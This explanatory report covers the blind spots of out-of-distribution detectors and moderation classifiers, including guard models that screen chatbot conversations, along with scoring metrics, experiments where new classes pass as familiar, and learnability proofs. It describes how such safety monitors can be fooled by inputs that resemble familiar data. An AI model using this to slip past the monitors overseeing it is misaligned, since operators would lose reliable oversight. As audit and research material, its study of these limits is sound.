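# Blind spots of out-of-distribution detection in content moderation, and how independent audits can test for them

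## How OOD detectors and moderation classifiers work, and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a branch of machine learning that deals with inputs from a different distribution than a model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution. An OOD detector, or novelty detector, scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Engineers want such detectors because models tend to make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs without signaling that anything is wrong. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%.

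Online services use similar models, called moderation classifiers, to label posts, images and messages as allowed or prohibited. They often label content by harm category, meaning a named type of prohibited content such as incitement to violence. A classifier's taxonomy is the list of harm categories its developers built it to recognise. A guard model is a moderation classifier that checks the inputs or outputs of a generative AI model such as a chatbot. All these classifiers learn from labelled examples, so they do best on harms that people have already noticed and collected examples of.

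People keep inventing new harms. An OOD detector could help catch them because it needs only a record of what is normal, not examples of each new harm. But it can miss a new harm, which may not look new. A system has a blind spot when it misses some kind of input systematically rather than by occasional error.

### Two questions, four combinations

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, put the division of labour as two questions. A guard model is there to settle "is this safe?", and an OOD detector to settle "is this something I've seen before?" They propose flagging a conversation when the answer to either question is no. Harm and unfamiliarity can come apart, which gives four combinations:

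| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar in appearance | A birthday greeting. Neither tool flags it, and neither should. | A well-known slur, which the classifier catches, or a new harm that resembles ordinary posts, which both tools can miss. |
| Unfamiliar in appearance | A recipe in a language absent from the training data. The detector raises a false alarm. | A new harm in a strange format. The classifier may miss it, but the detector has a fair chance. |

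False alarms on unfamiliar but harmless content can be common. When Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a monitor that combined a guard model with a distance-based detector flagged 98.4% of them.

This report focuses on harmful inputs that resemble the training data, because they are hard to catch. Suppose a platform's taxonomy has no category for financial crime, and criminals start posting job advertisements that recruit people to pass stolen money through their bank accounts. The classifier has no label for these posts, and the OOD detector doesn't flag them because its training data is full of similar, honest job advertisements. The posts are published even though both tools are working as their designers intended.

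### Three scores for unfamiliarity

The oldest of the common scores in deep learning, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced as a baseline, comes free with any classifier. For an input $x$, the network computes a raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x).$$

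$S_{\text{MSP}}$ is the maximum softmax probability. If a classifier gives a post 0.97 for "allowed", 0.02 for "spam" and 0.01 for "hate speech", the score is 0.97 and the detector treats the post as familiar. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the score is 0.40 and the detector may flag the post. Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed only that OOD inputs tend to have lower maximum probabilities than correctly classified ones, and that a threshold can use this difference. They did not claim that the probabilities measure confidence accurately, and the noise experiment shows that they do not.

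Another approach looks inside the network. Just before its verdict, a network represents the input as a long vector of numbers, its features $f(x)$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary around those means. The score is

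$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a very negative value means the input is unfamiliar. The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales distance relative to the features' ordinary spread. For example, if a single feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the mean, so its squared distance is 9. If the standard deviation were 6, the squared distance would be 1 and the value would look normal. Feng and colleagues use a simpler version for text, without classes. They fit a single Gaussian distribution to the features of safe training conversations and measure how far a new conversation is from it.

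The last of the three scores relies on a language model, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, perplexity is 20. High values mean the model predicts the text poorly. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) gives the formula without the minus sign, which produces the reciprocal, so low values in that paper mean unfamiliar text. Dividing by $T$ keeps long texts from looking unfamiliar just because they are long. But Feng and colleagues found that it also means a few odd tokens in a long conversation barely change the average.

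None of these formulas contains a term for harm, and they measure novelty in somewhat different senses. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that softmax scores measure doubt about which known label fits, while feature distances measure whether the network's internal representation of the input is unusual. They argue that neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

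The scores also require different levels of access to a system. Softmax probabilities are sometimes part of a classifier's output, but a Mahalanobis score requires the network's internals and statistics from its training data. Third-party auditors, who neither built nor operate the system, often have only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and read outputs. They usually can't compute the detector's score, so they have to infer blind spots from the inputs that get through.

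### What kind of newness

Data can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, while covariate shift changes the style, source or quality of the input but not its correct label. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) formally defines semantic shift as no overlap between the sets of training and test labels, and covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed.

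In moderation, a semantic shift occurs when money-laundering recruitment first appears on a platform that has only ever labelled spam and hate speech. A familiar racist insult in a new slang spelling is a covariate shift, because the correct label is still hate speech. The two call for different responses because the classifier should label the misspelt insult correctly without help, but has no correct label for the recruitment post.

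Most benchmarks use this definition. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of image detectors, counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog. Usage varies, though. Feng and colleagues call the harmless Swahili translations OOD even though the translations keep their original label.

Researchers also grade new classes by how similar they are to the known ones. A near-OOD input belongs to a new class that closely resembles the known classes, like the fraudulent job advertisement among honest ones. A far-OOD input belongs to a new class and also looks different, like the design of a gun part, posted as machine-tool code, when the classifier learned from chat messages. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD as semantic shift alone and far-OOD as semantic shift plus a large covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues are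 less strict. They sort small image sets by content, but they found that too ambiguous for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 diverse classes, so there they sorted the test sets by how hard they were to detect. Near-OOD is therefore harder on that benchmark partly because of how the test sets were sorted.

Their formal definition of OOD explains why near-OOD inputs are hard to detect. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if its probability is concentrated on pairs of input and label that have almost no probability under the training distribution. A fraudulent advertisement with the label "fraud" never occurs in the training data, so it is OOD by this definition. But the detector receives only the text, not the label, and similar text may be common in the training data.

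Two tools help testers tell these things apart. A held-out category test leaves one harm category out of the system's training data and measures how the system handles it. A matched harmless control is a harmless item that shares the topic, style and source of a harmful test item. If a detector flags fraudulent and honest advertisements from the same website equally often, it is probably responding to the website rather than the fraud.

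### Recall, false positives and the two meanings of FPR@95

At a given threshold, a moderation system's recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. An OOD detector's rates are defined the same way, with new items in place of harmful ones and familiar items in place of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

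AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive item above a random negative one. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5 (many papers print these as 100 and 50). Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the positive and negative classes does not change AUROC, provided the sign of the scores is also reversed.

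FPR@95 lacks this symmetry because it is an error rate at one threshold, which the tester sets so that the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class. Authors disagree on which class is positive, so the same name refers to two different errors.

Some papers treat familiar inputs as the positive class, so the false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of new inputs that a detector wrongly accepts. *In or Out?* (2023), Li and colleagues, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) all use FPR in this sense. For FPR@95, the tester sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lee and colleagues report the complement, the fraction of new images detected at that threshold. In one test, their method detected 90.9%, compared with 45.6% for an earlier method, which gives FPR@95 values of 9.1% and 54.4%.

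Other papers treat the new or harmful class as positive. The threshold is then set to catch 95% of that class, and FPR@95 is the false alarm rate. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, define it as the probability that an in-distribution input raises an alarm, and Arora, Huang and He report the same quantity under the name FAR95. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, apply this definition to safety filters, where FPR@95 is the share of safe prompts that a filter wrongly flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones.

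The two readings of FPR@95 can give very different figures for the same detector and data. Imagine 100 familiar posts and 100 new ones. Seventy of the new posts score as stranger than every familiar post, and the other thirty score as more ordinary than every familiar post, so AUROC is 0.70. If the threshold lets 95 of the familiar posts through, the thirty ordinary-looking new posts also get through, and FPR@95 is 30%. If the threshold must instead catch 95 of the new posts, it has to drop below the score of every familiar post, and FPR@95 is 100%. The 30% is the more direct figure for someone looking for blind spots, because it counts the misses. The 100% is the share of familiar posts that would be flagged if lowering the threshold were the only way to catch those misses.

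### Rare harms and strict thresholds

On a real platform, harmless posts vastly outnumber harmful ones, and this changes what a good score is worth. Take 10 million posts, of which 0.1% are harmful. That makes 10,000 harmful posts and 9,990,000 harmless ones. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate produces:

- 9,000 correct flags (90% of 10,000)
- 99,900 false flags (1% of 9,990,000)

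Only about 8% of the flags are correct. If a human reviewer needs thirty seconds per post, clearing the false flags alone takes more than 830 hours. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since a system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of the posts. AUROC doesn't reveal it either, because it doesn't depend on how common each class is, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against relying on it alone when the classes differ greatly in size. They add a measure based on precision, the share of flags that are correct. But precision depends on the mix of classes in the test set, and test sets tend to have a higher share of anomalies than real posts do. Hendrycks and colleagues used one anomalous example for every five normal ones. At that ratio, about 95% of the flags from the classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be correct.

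Operators therefore have a strong reason to set strict thresholds. In the example, for even half the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly one-eleventh of its earlier value. A stricter threshold usually lowers recall too. Suppose the operator raises the threshold until only 0.05% of harmless posts trigger it, and recall falls to 60%. False flags drop to 4,995, and slightly more than half of all flags are correct, but the system misses 4,000 harmful posts, up from 1,000.

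Experiments show the same trade-off. Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, a rate chosen for the benchmark that may not match any platform's. At that setting, their trained guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of a familiar kind, while a general instruction-following model prompted to rate conversations for safety caught 50.1%. They attribute the general model's weak results to a few safe conversations that it rated as highly unsafe, which made the 1% threshold so extreme that many unsafe conversations did not reach it.

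Requiring high recall instead causes more of harmless users' posts to be flagged. On OffensEval, a public collection of offensive posts, Ganguly and colleagues report that the best existing method they compared wrongly flagged 75.2% of safe prompts when it had to catch 95% of the harmful ones. On the imaginary platform, that rate would mean about 7.5 million false flags. Their own filter wrongly flagged 2.0%, which would still mean nearly 200,000.

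As an operator raises the threshold, the system first misses the harmful posts with the lowest scores. For a classifier, these are the posts that most resemble what the platform allows, so the missed posts are not a random sample of the harm. The classifier can miss every post in a small harm category while overall recall hardly changes.

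## Image and text experiments in which new classes pass as familiar

Li and colleagues used photographs to produce a real case like the invented example of the fraudulent job advertisement. They trained a small image network only on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The network classified these three classes with 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs and measured each picture's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known class. This distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

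In a plot of the network's features, the dogs overlap almost entirely with the cats. To separate cats from airplanes and trucks, a network needs only features that animals have and vehicles lack. Dogs have those features too, and nothing in training rewarded the network for telling cats from dogs. Confidence scores can fail in the same way. When Li and colleagues trained another small network on cars and trucks, it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

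Yang and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles might just as well be an animal-versus-vehicle classifier, in which case a cat isn't clearly new to it and the first network was right to group the dogs with the cats. A moderation classifier that groups fraudulent job advertisements with honest ones has also generalised sensibly, to "job advertisement", but it still lets the fraud reach the public.

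One fair criticism is that toy cases prove only that the failure can happen. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose these examples to support their argument in *Position*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, which is openly a position paper. Their tests on larger networks are better evidence of how much the failure matters.

### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

For those tests, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and three collections of new images: ImageNet-OOD, Textures (surface patterns such as stripes) and iNaturalist (photographs of species). To estimate how well a network's features could separate new images from familiar ones at best, they trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of labelled images of both kinds and is then tested on further images. No operator could train one for a harm that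 hasn't appeared yet. But if even the oracle can't tell a new image from familiar ones, a detector that has seen only familiar images is unlikely to.

They also gave the Mahalanobis distance some outside help. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which features vary most. Li and colleagues ran it on familiar and new images together, kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, and chose whichever number gave the highest AUROC. Writing $A$ for AUROC, the error of the ordinary distance then splits as follows:

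$$1-A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{PCA}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{PCA}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the ordinary distance scores 0.75, the helped distance 0.87 and the oracle 0.92. The ordinary distance's total error is 0.25. Of this, 0.08 arises because the features can't tell the images apart, and 0.12 because directions unrelated to the novelty obscure the relevant ones, which leaves 0.05.

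In the experiments, choosing the right directions raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. So these networks often represent the difference between new and familiar images, but the detector doesn't use the directions that show it. Familiar images can't be used to identify those directions, because the right ones depend on the kind of new image. For example, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse.

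The first part of the error, which Li and colleagues call irreducible, is irreducible only for a given network, since a different one may learn better features. The oracle is also linear, so a more flexible classifier might separate images that it can't, and Li and colleagues describe it as a proxy. Their argument for a limit is empirical, unlike the impossibility theorems in learning theory.

### Confident mistakes in images and text

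Detectors that rely on confidence also did badly. Li and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability with 14 image models on the same three collections. FPR@95, here the share of new images accepted as familiar, averaged 66.5%, whereas a detector that scored images at random would accept 95%. Three other scores based on the classifier's outputs also averaged over 60%. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax figure ranged from 83% for a small network to 56% for a very large one trained on internet-scale data.

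A classifier can be unsure of a label for reasons other than novelty. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mug and a lamp, and a classifier that must choose one label will spread its probability over all three. When Li and colleagues compared such multi-label ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was only around 0.6. Classifiers can also be confident about images from new classes. Pictures of striped surfaces belong to no ImageNet class, but the networks labelled them so confidently that every confidence score performed at about chance.

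For text, they used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. They then gave it sentence pairs from two other datasets and again counted new inputs accepted as familiar:

| New data | FPR@95 across four confidence scores |
|---|---|
| SNLI (sentences from image captions) | 95.0% to 95.7% |
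| QNLI (questions and text from Wikipedia) | 82.6% to 88.4% |

The paper's discussion puts QNLI above 92%, but its table contradicts this. The SNLI result is no better than random scoring, but SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so it is a covariate shift. A model that treats SNLI's captions as ordinary sentence pairs may be doing what its users want.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, provides a cleaner test of a new class in text. Balachandran fine-tuned a language model on posts from 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of online discussions, after removing the group about Macintosh hardware. The collection has several other groups about computers. Every detector that had seen only familiar posts scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on the missing group. A linear classifier with access to the labels reached 0.88, so much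 of the information needed to distinguish the missing group was present, but the detectors couldn't use it.

### Remedies that need to know what is coming

Li and colleagues examined popular fixes. Adding feature scores to confidence scores helped on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. It can't help where new and familiar classes have overlapping features, because the network computes its confidence from those features.

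Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, changes the training instead. The network sees a collection of outliers along with its normal data and learns to be unsure about them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\,\ell\big(f(x'),u\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, $u$ is the uniform distribution over the known classes, so with ten classes the network should give an outlier a probability of 0.1 for each. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method improved detection on most collections of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers used in training. However, accuracy fell by more than 10% on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered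 pictures of the known classes. A moderation classifier with the same weakness would miss known harms more often when users changed their style.

Another remedy is to add an "unknown" class and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknowns. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class covers new things that resemble its examples, and new kinds of harmful content may not resemble them.

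Reported gains from such training can also be misleading. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors on examples of new data and tested them in two ways. The usual test takes further images from the same collection. Their stricter test uses a collection that the detector has never seen. For a linear detector fitted to the network's features, the average AUROCs were:

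| Familiar data | No fitting | Fitted, same collection | Fitted, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, the fitted detector did worse on unseen collections than a score with no fitting, because it had mostly learned to recognise the collection used to fit it. Lee and Kang did find one safe practice, tuning a single constant on a designated validation set. They fitted detectors to finished networks rather than retraining the networks with outliers, so their result applies to outlier exposure only by analogy. The result does bear on the oracle, which also takes its training and test images from the same collection. The oracle's scores probably overstate its performance, and a general novelty detector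 is likely to make more errors than the oracle.

With an ensemble, an engineer trains several networks and treats disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. Bayesian methods similarly use a probability distribution over one network's parameters. Li and colleagues object that both approaches measure uncertainty about the right parameters, which more training data reduces whether or not new classes exist. They tested a Bayesian final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network. They didn't run the same experiment on a full ensemble, so their objection to ensembles rests mainly on reasoning.

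### Generative models and scale

Early results with generative models were very poor, even though these models seem better suited to the job because they estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, reproduced this well-known failure with Glow and PixelCNN++, two generative models trained on CIFAR-10. On photographs of house numbers, their AUROCs were 0.069 and 0.076. Scores so far below 0.5 mean that the models almost always rated the unfamiliar images as more likely than the familiar ones. Such models tend to give high probability to simple images, including blurry images and those with large areas of a single colour.

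Li and colleagues argue that better modelling wouldn't solve this. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is new depends on a ratio:

$$p(\text{OOD}\mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}.$$

The best score for separating new data from familiar data is the ratio of their probability densities, new over familiar, and a generative model of the familiar data estimates only the denominator. In a one-dimensional example, familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and new data one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally strange, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, rates every larger number as stranger and gets 0.92. The wrong model scores higher only because the new data lie to the right of the familiar data. If the new data had a mean of −2, its AUROC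 would be 0.08.

The same thing happened with real images. As Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a statistical model of ImageNet features, it got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A modern diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures.

Scale has helped more than the other remedies. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks of different sizes and training histories. On ImageNet-OOD, the share of error from indistinguishable features shrank slowly with scale. It was still over 5% for the largest network, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, so even the oracle would misrank more than one in twenty pairs of a new and a familiar image. The best of six practical detectors did worse than the oracle on every network. Li and colleagues still acknowledge that "extensive pre-training over many classes can be a useful intervention"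 and that it generally improves detection. This matters for moderation because a text classifier built on a large language model starts with features learned from far more than a platform's own labelled posts.

### Earlier evidence on what detectors respond to

Two earlier studies had shown that detectors with high benchmark scores could still have blind spots. Yoon and colleagues started with eleven detectors (they count ten in their text), all with AUROCs of at least 0.935 at telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers. They wanted to know whether some other house number, absent from the test set, would fool the detectors.

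They trained an image generator on the house numbers, so that each point $z$ in a 64-dimensional space produced a plausible new picture $g(z)$. Then they searched that space for pictures that a detector would accept. If $f$ is the detector's score, with high values for strange inputs, the search visits points with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{f(g(z))}{T}\right),$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly it favours low scores. The search began from 5,000 places and took 2,000 steps from each, keeping the most familiar-looking picture from every run. It needed only the detector's score, with no access to its internals.

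Detectors with nearly identical, near-perfect average scores had very different blind spots. On deliberately chosen worst cases, the Mahalanobis detector's score fell from 0.993 to 0.169, outlier exposure's from 0.997 to 0.620, and that of a self-supervised method called CSI from 0.998 to 0.893. Because the cases were chosen this way, the figures don't estimate how often ordinary house numbers get through. The Mahalanobis detector accepted pink and cyan images. In a second search, which used generated faces, a detector called SSD repeatedly accepted images of blonde white women. Similar detectors tended to share failures, while outlier exposure and CSI, which work differently, caught each other's worst cases.

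Yang and colleagues tested whether newer detectors respond to new classes or to differences in style. Most test collections come from a different source than the training data, so a detector can score well by separating the sources. To remove much of that difference, they built ImageNet-OOD from 31,807 images in ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from. They spent about 26 hours checking classes and images by hand, then ran nine detectors on 13 networks.

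On an older collection from another source, the best of the newer methods beat the maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points of AUROC (0.901 against 0.846). On ImageNet-OOD, no method beat it by even one point. Yang and colleagues also mixed sketches of known objects with photographs of unknown ones. In pairs of one sketch and one photograph, the ViM detector rated the sketch as stranger about 68% of the time, compared with 54% for the softmax score. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich made three newer detectors rate it as much stranger, although the classifier still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence.

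One experiment used networks with random parameters, which had never seen any data. Nothing is familiar to such a network, so a sound detector should score 0.5 on everything. Scores on ImageNet-OOD were near 0.5, but the detectors consistently flagged blurry images as new and accepted noisy ones as familiar, so some of what they pick up is unrelated to what a network has learned. A moderation tool that behaved this way would flag a new format or language but pass a new harm written in the platform's usual style.

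### How much has improved since

Near-OOD detection results have since improved. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large modern image network. The best AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was 0.962, whereas none of the nine detectors that Yang and colleagues tested had averaged more than 0.81. The best on NINCO, a hand-checked near-OOD collection, was 0.967. FPR@95, again the share of new images accepted as familiar, was 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) also reports consistent gains on NINCO from a modified Mahalanobis distance, especially for networks with broad pre-training. For text, *AP-OOD* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.964 on summarisation data. Summarisation has no classes, so that result does not show how the method would treat a new kind of post that reads like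 a known one.

Some earlier failures also came from flawed tests. Older collections of "new" images contain objects from ImageNet's own classes, so a detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong. Balachandran found a more serious mistake in a test with scanned documents, where a detector scored 0.326 on supposedly new memos that had been in its training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911. But faulty tests don't explain most of the evidence. Balachandran checked 24 standard benchmark pairs for the same flaw and got one warning, from a pair that was probably difficult rather than contaminated.

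The high scores of EVA02-L should also be discounted somewhat, because the network had trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD, so many of the "new" classes were not new to it. Li and colleagues saw detection improve sharply for other networks with the same training. Rozumnyi and colleagues also report the best of 21 detectors for each collection, but an operator can't know which detector will be best before the new inputs arrive. Across their fifteen collections, seven different detectors had the lowest error on at least one, which fits what Yoon and colleagues found four years earlier.

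Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a much harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They searched its validation images for objects that the original annotators had assigned to one of the 1,000 classes but that belong to none of them. One example is a Denison barb, a small fish labelled "electric ray". Annotators confirmed 655 such images from 522 classes. With EVA02-L, even the best detector accepted 65.0% of them as familiar. This rate can't be generalized to all new classes because every image in the set had already fooled people, but inputs that fool people are also the ones a moderation system most needs help with.

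Another experiment in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* gives the clearest account of what is missing. It uses models that match images to text. The detector compares an image with the names of the 1,000 known classes and with a list of other names, and flags it if the other names match too well. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses the same general idea and reports an AUROC of 0.84 on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the list. For the strongest model, SigLIP2-g, the results were:

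| List of other names | New images accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| 5,000 terms from a general dictionary | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, written by a language model | 51.3% |
| The 522 correct names | 6.0% |

The model could already tell most of these images apart from the known classes when given the right names. Using a language model's guesses at those names removed less than a third of the errors. Instead of the 522 names, a moderation team would need a description of the new harm, which it doesn't have when the first posts appear.

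## What has been proved about novelty that cannot be detected

The experiments don't show whether anyone could build a detector without these failures. Part of the answer comes from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what an algorithm can infer from examples. No detector can avoid errors when some inputs could have come from either the known distribution or the new one. A detector trained only on known inputs can fail even when the two distributions have no inputs in common. It can succeed if the engineer knows something more about the data, for example that new inputs always lie some minimum distance from familiar ones.

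### When known and new inputs overlap

Suppose that a fifth of honest job advertisements and half of fraudulent ones consist of exactly the same sentence, and that all the others are easy to tell apart. A detector that uses only the text must treat every copy of the sentence alike, however much training data it has. It can either accept them all and miss half of the fraud, or flag them all, including a fifth of the honest advertisements.

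The better choice depends on how common fraud is. If 10% of advertisements are fraudulent, accepting the sentence is a mistake for 5% of all advertisements and flagging it is a mistake for 18%. If half are fraudulent, the figures are 25% and 10%. A detector trained only on honest advertisements has no data on how common fraud is, so it can't determine which choice is better.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. They write the error of a detection rule $h$ as

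$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the error on known inputs, $R^{\text{out}}$ is the error on new ones and $\alpha$ is the share of new inputs. They then consider a set of possible situations $D$, each with its own known and new distributions. Detection is learnable over that set if some algorithm $A$, given a sample $S$ of $n$ known inputs, satisfies

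$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D\big(A(S)\big) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n)\to 0,$$

in every situation in the set. The term $\inf_h R_D(h)$ is the lowest error that any available rule could reach. So "learnable" means that the algorithm approaches the best possible result, which may still include errors.

Because the algorithm never sees new inputs and doesn't know $\alpha$, it has to choose one rule that comes close to the best for every value of $\alpha$. It can do so only if

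$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

In the example, a rule that accepts everything makes no errors on honest advertisements, and a rule that flags everything makes none on fraudulent ones, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is 5% when a tenth of the advertisements are fraudulent, so the two sides differ and detection isn't learnable. Fang and colleagues show that, for the same reason, detection isn't learnable over the set of all possible situations, except with trivial sets of rules. They prove a similar result for AUROC, so postponing the choice of threshold doesn't help.

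### Failure without overlap

Now suppose that no text is ever both honest and fraudulent. Of a million possible posts, 999,999 are normal and equally common, and one is a new harm. A detector trains on 10,000 normal posts, so its training data covers at most about 1% of them. It will miss the harm if it accepts all unseen posts, but flagging them all would flag about 99% of the normal ones. With many millions of training posts, it could find the harmful one by elimination, but the same problem would return with a billion possible posts.

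Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this failure for sets of rules whose VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, is finite. Finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, where the algorithm has examples of every class, but it doesn't guarantee learnability in out-of-distribution detection.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a more flexible detector also fails, a question the earlier proof left open. This detector can use any rule and collect as many examples as a situation requires, instead of a number fixed in advance. But after any finite sample, infinitely many pairs of known and new distributions still fit the examples, and a detector that is safe under all of them has to flag a large share of known inputs.

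There is also a proof that no learning rule can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every situation without overlap, where $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are new. If 10% of inputs are new, this limit is 9%. A detector that never flags anything has an error of 10%, so a guarantee that covers all such situations can be at most one percentage point better than flagging nothing.

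### Conditions that make detection learnable

Stronger assumptions change the answer. Garov and Chaudhuri work out several cases, all without overlap:

| Additional assumption | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| New inputs lie more than a known distance $\tau$ from all known inputs | Yes |
| The probability density of known inputs, or of new ones, changes smoothly within known limits | Yes |
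| Known inputs occupy a convex region, with no dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Known inputs occupy a convex region and have a probability density, so none of their probability sits on the region's edge | Yes, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every situation |

For the distance and smoothness assumptions, an engineer can also set the number of examples in advance if the known inputs lie within a region of known size.

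The distance case has a simple algorithm. The detector draws a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training example and accepts whatever falls inside one. New inputs are all farther than $\tau$ from every training example, so the detector accepts none of them. It raises many false alarms at first, but these become rarer as more training examples fill the familiar region with balls. Mahalanobis detectors also rely on the idea that new inputs lie far from old ones. However, the algorithm requires $\tau$ in advance, and a fraudster who copies an honest advertisement and changes only the phone number creates an input that is almost no distance from the original.

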